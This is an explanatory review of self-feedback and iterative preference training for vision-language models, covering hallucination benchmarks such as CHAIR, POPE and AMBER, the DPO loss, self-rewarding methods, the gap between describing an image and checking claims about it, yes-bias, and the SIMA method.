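# Self-feedback and iterative self-alignment of vision-language models

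## Vision-language models, hallucination and preference training

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and writes text, such as a caption, a long description or an answer to a question. Researchers also call these models LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs. A persistent fault of VLMs is hallucination, which means writing statements that the image contradicts or does not show. In one family of remedies, the model writes several answers about the same image, a labeler (the model that scores or ranks answers) marks some as better than others, and training on these comparisons makes the better answers more probable. When the labeler is the model being trained, or a copy of it from the current or an earlier round, the comparisons are self-feedback, and researchers call the repeated procedure self-alignment.

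Self-feedback is attractive partly because it costs less. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons of VLM answers. That is cheap once, but less so if new comparisons are needed every time the model changes. Many groups have instead bought comparisons from a large proprietary model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this mostly copies the proprietary model's ability into a smaller one and doesn't show how to train without such a teacher.

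### How a VLM is built

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the design that most self-feedback experiments use. LLaVA has three parts. An image encoder (CLIP, a network trained beforehand to match pictures with their captions) turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted vectors and the user's prompt as a single sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

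The original LLaVA used a single matrix as its connector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 × 336 pixels. At that resolution the encoder produces 576 vectors per picture, in a 24 × 24 grid (*Imp*, 2024), so each vector corresponds to a patch 14 pixels wide. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for a VLM. A large share of the results in this literature comes from LLaVA-1.5, which is now an old and small model.

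Training the original LLaVA took two stages. The first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second trained the connector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the second-stage replies from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

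The finished model assigns a probability to every possible answer. For an image $X_v$, a prompt $X_q$ and an answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, that probability is a product over the tokens:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on the image and also on the words already written. Nothing in the formula fixes how much weight the image gets.

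### Why the text can be plausible and wrong

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that captioned a photograph of a meal "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," although the photograph showed no fork. To trace the error, the researchers trained one network to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image-only network predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the words-only network predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Across the captioning models in the study, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the words-only network's predictions.

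VLMs also invent objects that a scene would usually contain. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined four early VLMs on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most common kinds in the collection. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects came from the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables.

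Low image resolution can also cause hallucination. When Liu and colleagues raised the input of LLaVA-1.5 to 448 × 448 pixels, hallucination fell markedly. They argue that training descriptions often mention details too fine for the encoder to resolve, so a model trained to reproduce them learns to write details it has no evidence for. If they are right, preference training can teach a model to stop guessing, but it cannot restore details that the image encoder lost.

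### Measuring hallucination

The oldest measure in common use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto the 80 COCO kinds ("player" becomes "person") and compares the result with the objects that human annotators marked or named in their own captions. It yields two numbers:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

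If a caption describes a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench, but the picture shows no bench, one of the three objects mentioned is absent. CHAIR_I is therefore 0.33, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIR_S. Researchers now typically prompt models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), and often use 500 random COCO images, as in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025).

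CHAIR is sensitive to the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", CHAIR_S was 32.7%, and when they asked for "a brief description", it was 62.7%. CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can lower its score by writing less. Some papers, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), therefore also report recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

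Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues run it with eight different prompts to steady the result, and report the share of responses with an invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented. These measures are equivalent to CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I, but scores can only be compared safely within one paper's set-up. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B on Object HalBench, Yu and colleagues report that 27.8% of mentioned objects are invented, while Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, report a CHAIR_I of 14.9% for the same model.

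*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures omission directly, using 1,004 images annotated with all visible objects, including those in the background. It scores each description on CHAIR, on whether it contains any hallucination (Hal), and on the share of annotated objects it mentions (Cover). A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that come from a list of absent objects annotators expected models to imagine. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%). AMBER also has a separate set of yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and contact between them. Some papers, including Yu and colleagues', report only this part, so their AMBER scores don't measure coverage.

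POPE, from Li and colleagues, consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half. The absent objects are chosen in three settings: random, popular, and "adversarial", which uses objects that often appear beside those in the image. The full test has 27,000 questions, with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image in each setting, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). The even split matters because many early VLMs answered yes to almost every question. In the random setting, mPLUG-Owl answered yes 96% of the time and reached 53% accuracy.

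MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions covering eight types of task and twelve categories of object. Sun and colleagues wrote the questions and selected ones that the original LLaVA got wrong. GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written answer and a list of objects. With so few questions, a difference of four percentage points is only about four answers. *RLHF-V* (2023) used GPT-4 on this benchmark only to score informativeness and had people judge hallucination. Its own human evaluation, MHumanEval, combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions with 50 prompts from Object HalBench, and human raters decide whether each response contains a hallucination. MHumanEval is the most credible of the measures for errors beyond missing or invented objects, but with 146 samples it is also one of the noisiest.

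### Direct preference optimization

Nearly all the training in this field uses preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. When people label the pairs, what the model learns depends on the instructions they were given. Sun and colleagues told their raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only in a tie.

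The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model on them, then to adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers earned high reward $r$ without straying far from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward, the best solution to that problem has a known form:

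$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

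$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\bigl[\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\bigr], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the input, which for a VLM means the image and the prompt together.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs. The sum divided by $|\mathcal{D}|$, the number of pairs, is an average over that set.
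- $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training began.
- $d(y)$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. A small $\beta$ permits large departures.

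Suppose the plate of broccoli also holds carrots, and the pair consists of "A plate of food with broccoli and carrots" (preferred) and "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" (rejected). The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Answer | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\log \pi_\theta$ after some training | Difference | Times $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrots (preferred) | −14.0 | −11.0 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
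| fork (rejected) | −12.0 | −15.0 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The reference model favors the fork by a factor of $e^2$, about 7. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. After some training, the bracket equals 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is 0.65, and the loss has fallen to 0.44. The model now favors the carrots by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. Each pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the bracket with its sign reversed, and for this pair this factor has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight.

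The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, so it would be just as low if the carrots answer had dropped to −15 and the fork answer to −19, making both less probable than before. The label is also the only source of information about whether the fork is really there, so if the labeler swaps the two answers, the same procedure trains the model to favor the fork answer.

The reference model limits how far training can move the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as an implicit constraint on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without such a constraint, a model can drift into text that the preference labels don't cover, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

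### Sampling, labeling, training, repeating

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for a fixed dataset, ideally one whose answers came from the reference model, though in practice people reuse public collections. Because the model changes during training while the dataset stays fixed, the pairs eventually correct mistakes the model no longer makes and miss new ones. Zhou and colleagues also argue that when other models or people write the pairs, the target model can often distinguish preferred from rejected answers too easily, so it learns little from them.

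Fresh sampling addresses both problems, and leads to the loop that recurs throughout this literature:

1. Sample several answers to each image and prompt from the current model.
2. Label them, that is, score or rank them, and form preference pairs.
3. Train the current model on the pairs, usually with DPO.
4. Repeat with the updated model. One such cycle is a round.

Yu and colleagues tested a related precaution on LLaVA-1.5 7B. They sampled both answers in a pair from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, so that the answers would differ in content more than in style. The trained model hallucinated in 10.1% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 25.7% without the precaution.

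Implementations differ in what they renew each round. Yu and colleagues pick a set of instructions at the start of every round. Zhou and colleagues use the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts in all three rounds and renew only the answers. They also replace the reference model each round with the model from the previous round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same choice in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where their formal account of the loop uses the current model as the sampler, the source of the rewards and the reference. A reference that is updated every round limits how much the model can change in one round but not in total, so after several rounds the model can be very different from the one that started.

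### Self-rewarding in text models

Researchers adapted this loop for VLMs from work on text-only language models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt. It graded each answer three times from 0 to 5 against a written list of criteria, and the average was the final score. The best and worst answers became a preference pair. The researchers then ran two rounds of DPO, the first on 3,964 pairs and the second on 6,942.

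The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. More surprisingly, the model also became a somewhat better grader. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the DPO rounds contained no new grading examples.

The result should be discounted somewhat because the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and judges tend to favor long answers, as Yuan and colleagues point out. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also attributes to existing self-rewarding methods. Grading was also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Before the grading examples were added, one wording gave 65.1% agreement with people and another gave 26.6%. The method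 also relied on outside help. The grading examples were based on human rankings, a separate fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared checkpoints to determine when training should stop.

A text model grading its own answer works from the same text a human grader would. Self-grading carries an additional risk for a VLM, which can mention a fork because of learned word associations and then approve it for the same reason, with little influence from the picture on either step. Zhou and colleagues give this as their main reason for not applying the text method to VLMs unchanged.

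### Who supplies the labels

The source of the labels therefore matters. A stronger teacher, such as GPT-4V labeling for a 7-billion-parameter model, can pass on knowledge that the student lacks, and any gain may be imitation. Peer feedback comes from a different model of about the same size and ability. In self-feedback, the trained model judges its own outputs, but the labels may still contain an external signal, meaning information from outside that model and the unlabeled images. Zhou and colleagues, for example, let LLaVA-1.5 score its own sentences but add a CLIP score for how well each sentence matches the picture.

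Authors apply these distinctions loosely. Yu and colleagues present their method as learning from peers of comparable or equal ability, but in one of their two main experiments the labeler is a stronger teacher, though one with open weights. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labels the answers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model almost five times smaller. Before this training, LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 12.6% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 54.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Their other experiment is a cleaner test of self-feedback because OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, labels its own answers. Such labels can only help if the model judges claims more reliably than it describes images, which is plausible if checking one stated claim is easier than describing a whole picture.

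## The gap between describing an image and checking a claim about it

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which LLaVA-1.5 wrote that a clock hung on the wall of a room that had no clock. When asked whether there was a clock in the image, the same model correctly answered no. They call this difference the generative–discriminative gap, meaning that the model is more accurate when it checks a stated claim than when it describes the image freely. Researchers working on text models call the same idea the generation–verification gap or the generator–validator gap.

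### Defining the gap

A fair measure of the gap has to test the model on the same claims in both tasks. Subtracting one benchmark score from another can mislead because the scores may cover different claims. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for LLaVA-1.5 7B on AMBER. Of the objects the model mentions in its descriptions, 92.2% are in the image, but it correctly answers only 71.5% of the yes/no questions about absent objects. These scores make the model look far better at describing than at checking. However, it mentions only about half of the annotated objects and can stick to the obvious ones, whereas the benchmark's designers chose the questions.

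Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give such a definition for factual questions in text, where the model checks its own answers. The definition carries over to claims about images:

- $\alpha$ is the share of the model's own claims that are false, so its accuracy as a describer is $1-\alpha$.
- $a$ is the share of its true claims that it affirms when asked about them.
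- $r$ is the share of its false claims that it rejects when asked about them.

Its accuracy as a checker is then $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha r$, and the gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Delta = (1-\alpha)a + \alpha r - (1-\alpha) = \alpha r - (1-\alpha)(1-a)$$

The first term on the right is the share of claims that are false and rejected, and the second is the share that are true but rejected. So $\Delta$ is positive exactly when most of the model's "no" answers are right, and it is zero if the model always answers yes. Since most of what a VLM writes is true, even a mild tendency to reject true claims can make $\Delta$ negative.

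A labeler can rank two answers better than chance without a positive gap, as long as it rejects false claims more often than true ones.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for text models. Under this standard, the probability that a model gives to an answer when writing should correlate with its confidence when checking, across all candidate answers, including those it would not write. For Gemma-2-2B, on questions about which category a thing belongs to, the correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among correct answers and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

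Their training method raised the overall correlation to 0.94 by fitting the checker to the writer, but the checker became slightly worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, falling from 97.0 to 93.5 on a scale where 50 is chance. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement, since a model can also close it by checking less accurately.

### Why checking might be easier

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to language habits, such as mentioning a fork beside broccoli when the image has none. A model that has been describing a living room is likely to mention a clock or a potted plant next, whether or not the image contains one. A yes/no question about a single object comes without that preceding description, so the image should have more influence on the answer.

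Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Hal-Eval*, found a pattern that fits this account. They trained a detector to sort hallucinations by type, including invented events, such as a kangaroo that hops near some zebras in search of food. Invented events made up 7% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations when its descriptions were about 10 tokens long, and 41% when they were about 85 tokens long. A blurry patch of an image probably couldn't suggest a whole event, so the text the model has already written seems the likelier source.

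Davidson and colleagues point out that checking usually requires a choice between two words, while writing requires a series of choices, each of which can go wrong. This difference alone would produce a gap. The clock example can't distinguish this explanation from the previous one, because the yes/no question removes the earlier text, names the object and shortens the answer all at once.

Davidson and colleagues also show how a gap can arise in training. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open text models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually narrowed as both abilities improved. GPT 5.4, a 2026 commercial model, showed a similar pattern on basketball scores. For games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time,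 accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. It did poorly at both tasks on winning lottery numbers, which few texts mention, and well at both on well-documented stock prices.

If perception behaves like memory in this respect, the gap should be largest for objects that a VLM half recognizes and close to zero for objects that it recognizes easily or not at all. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments contain no images, but it is consistent with a limit of the architecture. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same image encoder output to describe an image and to check a claim about it. If the encoder has lost a small object, or has made a coat rack look like a person, the model also has to answer yes/no questions from that faulty output.

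### How many of its own errors LLaVA-1.5 catches

To measure the gap, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 7B caption 500 random COCO images and used CHAIR to find the objects it had hallucinated. They then asked the model about each of these objects ("Is there a clock in the image?") and deleted from the captions those for which it answered no. CHAIR_S fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and CHAIR_I from 14.3% to 9.3%. They take this as confirmation that the model has an unused ability to verify its own output, and they use that ability in a training method where the model scores each sentence as it writes.

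These figures imply a fairly low rate of detection. Suppose the captions contain 1,000 mentions of objects, so 143 are wrong. If the model catches $x$ of them, deletion leaves $143-x$ errors among $1000-x$ mentions:

$$\frac{143-x}{1000-x} = 0.093 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 55$$

When asked directly about its 143 hallucinations, the model catches 55 (38%) and affirms the other 88 (62%). The true share affirmed may be a little lower, because CHAIR also counts an object as hallucinated if the annotators overlooked it, and then "yes" is the right answer. The number of captions with an error falls from 245 to 180, so about a quarter of the faulty captions become error-free.

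A bigger problem is that the researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be absent. Every "no" was therefore correct, and the test could not show how often the model would wrongly reject objects that were present. On this test, a coin toss would have beaten the model by removing about half of the 143 hallucinations and lowering CHAIR_I to 7.7%. The experiment measures $r$, which is about 0.38, but not $a$, so it cannot show whether the model is more accurate at checking than at describing. Even if the model never rejected a true object, its accuracy would rise only from 85.7% when describing to 91.2% when checking.

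Han and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. They turned the claims in long descriptions into yes/no questions, put these to the model that had written the descriptions, and checked by hand whether 100 of the short answers were right. For LLaVA-1.5 7B the results were:

| Type of claim | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| An object exists | 94% | 97% |
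| An object has an attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Two objects stand in a relation | 77% | 74% |

LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a later model in the same family, gave similar results. The sample is small, since 100 questions are split across three types of claim and two answers, and each percentage is based on an average of about 17 questions. The high figure for "yes" on existence is also less impressive than it looks, because most mentioned objects are real. At the error rate in Chen and colleagues' captions, a model that always answered "yes" would be right 86% of the time.

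The 94% for "no" is more informative. If it also holds for Chen and colleagues' captions, the model would make only three or four wrong rejections alongside the 55 correct ones, and the gap would be about +5 percentage points. POPE gives a more pessimistic estimate. There, the same model wrongly denies about 10% of the objects that are present. At that rate it would reject 86 true mentions while catching 55 false ones, and the gap would be −3 points. The first estimate is probably closer, because Han and colleagues tested claims from the model's own descriptions, while POPE asks about many objects that the model would never have mentioned. So LLaVA-1.5 most likely does check the existence of objects better than it describes them, but only modestly. The evidence is weaker for attributes and relations, where about a fifth to a quarter of both "yes" and "no" answers were wrong. When Han and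 colleagues turned such checks into preference pairs for captions, existence claims gave the most effective signal.

### Plausible errors are the hardest to catch

The POPE estimate comes from *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which reports LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy and how often it answers yes. Half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent, so these two numbers determine both error rates. In the adversarial setting, the model is 82.2% accurate and answers yes to 57.9% of the questions. It therefore answers yes for 90% of the objects that are present and 26% of those that are absent.

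The same calculation for the other settings allows a comparison of how often LLaVA-1.5 7B affirms various kinds of absent object:

| Absent objects in the questions | Affirmed | Data from |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, chosen at random | 9% | Chan and colleagues |
| POPE, common in the dataset | 14% | Chan and colleagues |
| POPE, often found beside objects in the image | 26% | Chan and colleagues |
| AMBER existence questions | 29% | Han and colleagues |
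| Objects the model itself had hallucinated | 61% | Chen and colleagues |

The studies used different images and prompts, so small differences mean little. However, the value in the last row is more than twice as high as any other. Selection explains some of this gap, because the last row covers only objects that had already misled the model once. But these are also the only false objects a model has to catch when it checks its own descriptions, so a good POPE score overstates how well the model will label its own output.

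Image-matching models also become less accurate as the task gets harder. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested whether OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, could pick the image that matched a caption. OpenCLIP made no errors when the wrong images were unrelated to the caption, but its accuracy fell to about 69% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did well on both versions. The paradox is that generative models recognize good outputs less reliably than a person who could produce equally good ones. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because they compare a model with itself, and recognition was still more accurate than generation in the image experiments. However, those experiments are weak evidence about self-checking because Midjourney made the pictures and other models judged them.

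### Yes-bias

Many VLMs tend to answer yes whatever the image shows. This yes-bias matters for self-feedback because a self-check is usually a yes/no question about something the model has just written.

LLaVA-1.5 7B is strongly biased toward answering yes when the claim is a full sentence. Chan and colleagues tested it on Winoground, where the captions in each pair contain the same words in a different order and only one fits the image. The correct answer is yes half the time, but the model answered yes 95% of the time. It affirmed 99% of the true captions and rejected only 8% of the false ones. On SugarCrepe, where true and false captions differ by a small edit, it rejected about 15% of the false ones. A checker like this rarely rejects true claims, but it gives nearly every answer the same score. A preference pair needs a difference in score, so errors about who is doing what to whom would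 mostly go uncorrected.

Chan and colleagues trace part of the bias to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input. In the last quarter of its layers, LLaVA-1.5 puts a lot of weight on the fixed text that comes before the image and carries no information about it. When the researchers redistributed that weight to the image and the question, the share of "yes" answers on Winoground fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 7% to 20%.

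On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions that includes optical illusions, putting all of the weight on the image raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.5%, while putting it all on the question raised accuracy to 58.0%. The model seems not to have been using the wording of the claim closely enough, which fits poorly with the idea that a question fixes attention on the claim. A yes/no question may free the model from the habits of running description but make it prone to agreeing with the claim.

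The change also lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 88.7% in POPE's random setting, where the model had shown almost no bias. Some models are biased toward answering no instead. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether a whole caption accurately reflected an image, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes 23% of the time in the test of object errors and affirmed only 36% of the correct captions. InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, answered yes to 98% of the same questions. The direction and size of the bias depend on both the model and the form of the question, so a check that works for single objects may not work for whole sentences or captions.

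### Counting and visual reasoning

Some claims about an image are as hard for a model to check as to write. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they counted correctly 17% of the time, and about three quarters of their answers matched the normal object.

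The researchers also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about the five-legged animals. The models answered correctly 25% of the time. This was eight percentage points better than their counting, so there is a gap in a narrow sense, but random guessing would score 50%. Like a self-check, the question repeats the exact claim a biased model would have written, and the models usually confirmed it. Telling them to double-check helped only marginally.

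Some of these errors arise in the language model rather than the image encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' encoders, and it counted legs correctly 95% of the time. The information therefore reached the language model, but a prior about dogs overrode it both when the model described the image and when it checked a claim about it. This is the risk that Zhou and colleagues saw in letting VLMs grade themselves.

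In visual mathematics the gap can reverse, with models worse at judging answers than at producing them. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models based on Qwen, five of them trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Each model wrote four answers to each geometry problem, and the final answer was either the most common of the four or the one the model judged best. The most common answer was right more often than the model's choice for four of the six models. For three of them, the model's choice was less accurate than a single answer generated without sampling. VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy fell from 44.2% with the single answer to 27.5% with its own choice.

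Wu and colleagues also had the models judge the answers without the image, and conclude that the models judge better that way. In the geometry results, this holds for only two of the six models. Removing the image lowered the other four models' scores by less than one percentage point, which suggests that they had hardly used it to judge. These results don't undermine the findings about objects, because choosing the best of four worked-out solutions is harder than confirming that a clock exists. But they do mean that a gap in object recognition isn't evidence of a gap in reasoning.

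### Evidence from newer models

Few studies directly measure the gap on VLMs released since 2025, and most of the evidence is indirect. Qwen2.5-VL, released in early 2025, is the best studied. *VaPR* (2025) reports that it still tends to answer yes even when the right answer is no on NaturalBench, a set of paired images and questions designed to expose this kind of bias. The mathematics result also holds for Qwen2.5-VL. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), the unmodified 7B model scored 57.9% on the MathVista benchmark with one answer per question, and 55.7% when it picked from four of its own answers.

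In an experiment in *When to Rethink* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL answered more accurately when a separate model, InternVL3, judged each answer with a yes or no that determined whether Qwen2.5-VL kept the answer or tried again. Larger judges generally helped more. The feedback came from a peer or a teacher, depending on the judge's size, so the experiment shows that yes/no checks can be useful, but not that Qwen2.5-VL could supply them itself.

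Training results suggest that self-checks help stronger models less. Han and colleagues trained several models on preferences derived from each model's own short answers. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but only from 26.6% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The newer model may also affirm most of its remaining errors when it checks them. The training settings differed, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

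Even strong proprietary models struggle to check claims when the task requires more than a yes or no. Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) found this in *GAVEL*, where models had to detect an error in a caption, explain it and locate the evidence in the image. More reasoning also does not reliably reduce a model's tendency to agree. In Davidson and colleagues' tests with text, greater reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, but reduced the bias toward acceptance in Google's Gemini 3 models.

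Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL 8B as a teacher and report that it has an F1 score of 88.9% on POPE, against 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. F1 combines the accuracy of a model's "yes" answers with the share of present objects it finds. The lead is small for a model about two years newer, and the score covers only objects chosen by the benchmark. Chen and colleagues did not ask Qwen3-VL to check the objects in its own descriptions, so the score does not establish the gap between how well it describes and how well it checks. A test of that gap would have to include the objects it described correctly as well as those it invented.

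## Asking the model which of its answers is better

The simplest way to turn a model's checking ability into preference pairs is to show it two of its own answers and ask which is better. Zhou and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method, which scores single sentences instead. For each image and prompt, they sampled two answers from LLaVA-1.5, then asked the same model to judge which was closer to the image and had fewer errors. The model saw no reference answer and could reply only "response 1" or "response 2", without giving reasons. Its choice became the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

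| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 48.8 | 24.0 | 48.3 | 37.0 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 14.9 | 6.7 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| POPE accuracy | 85.9 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 61.2 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

The share of captions with an invented object halved for the 7B model. Training on the human corrections from RLHF-V lowered it only to 29.7% in the same comparison. But both models got worse on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of 60 open-ended questions about 24 varied images, where GPT-4 grades the answers.

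The two results are compatible if the models learned to avoid errors partly by saying less or being vaguer. Zhou and colleagues give the average answer length for their own method but not for this baseline, so the explanation remains a guess. One of their examples fits it. The original LLaVA-1.5 ends its description of a city bus by locating three pedestrians and a traffic light, while the self-trained model ends with remarks on the importance of public transport to city dwellers, which CHAIR can't penalize.

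### SIMA: a critic with criteria and a reference answer

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, gave the judge much more help. Their method, SIMA, has four steps:

1. The researchers draw 17,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's own instruction data, using its detailed descriptions and reasoning questions.
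2. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and another by random sampling.
3. The same model compares the two answers under a long critic prompt, writes a reason and names the better one.
4. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The critic prompt lists three criteria: whether an answer gets the objects, their attributes, and the relations between them right. It also contains two worked examples of a comparison and the dataset's reference answer to the question. The criteria refer to that reference answer throughout. For example, a good response mentions few objects that the reference doesn't. A model could in principle make most of the comparison from the texts alone, without looking at the image.

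Wang and colleagues say SIMA needs no external models or data because LLaVA has already trained on these reference answers. That is true of the data, but the labels still contain an external signal, because the critic is given GPT-4's reference answers when it picks the better response.

One of the worked examples also sets a questionable standard. Its reference describes a horse in a field with one potted plant nearby. The first answer mentions two potted plants and a book, and the second mentions neither. The second answer gets credit in the supplied reasoning for avoiding the inaccuracies, with no penalty for leaving out the real plant.

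SIMA lowered CHAIR_S from 50.8% to 40.9% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 48.6% to 45.8% for the 13B model. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 7B model to prefer the reference answer over its own, CHAIR_S fell only to 47.3%. The references helped more when used to rank the model's own answers than when used as the preferred answers, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that pairs work better when both answers come from the same model.

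Wang and colleagues tested the criteria by removing them from the prompt and having the model rank the same answers again. About a fifth of its judgments changed.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Untrained | SIMA without criteria | SIMA with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 50.8 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
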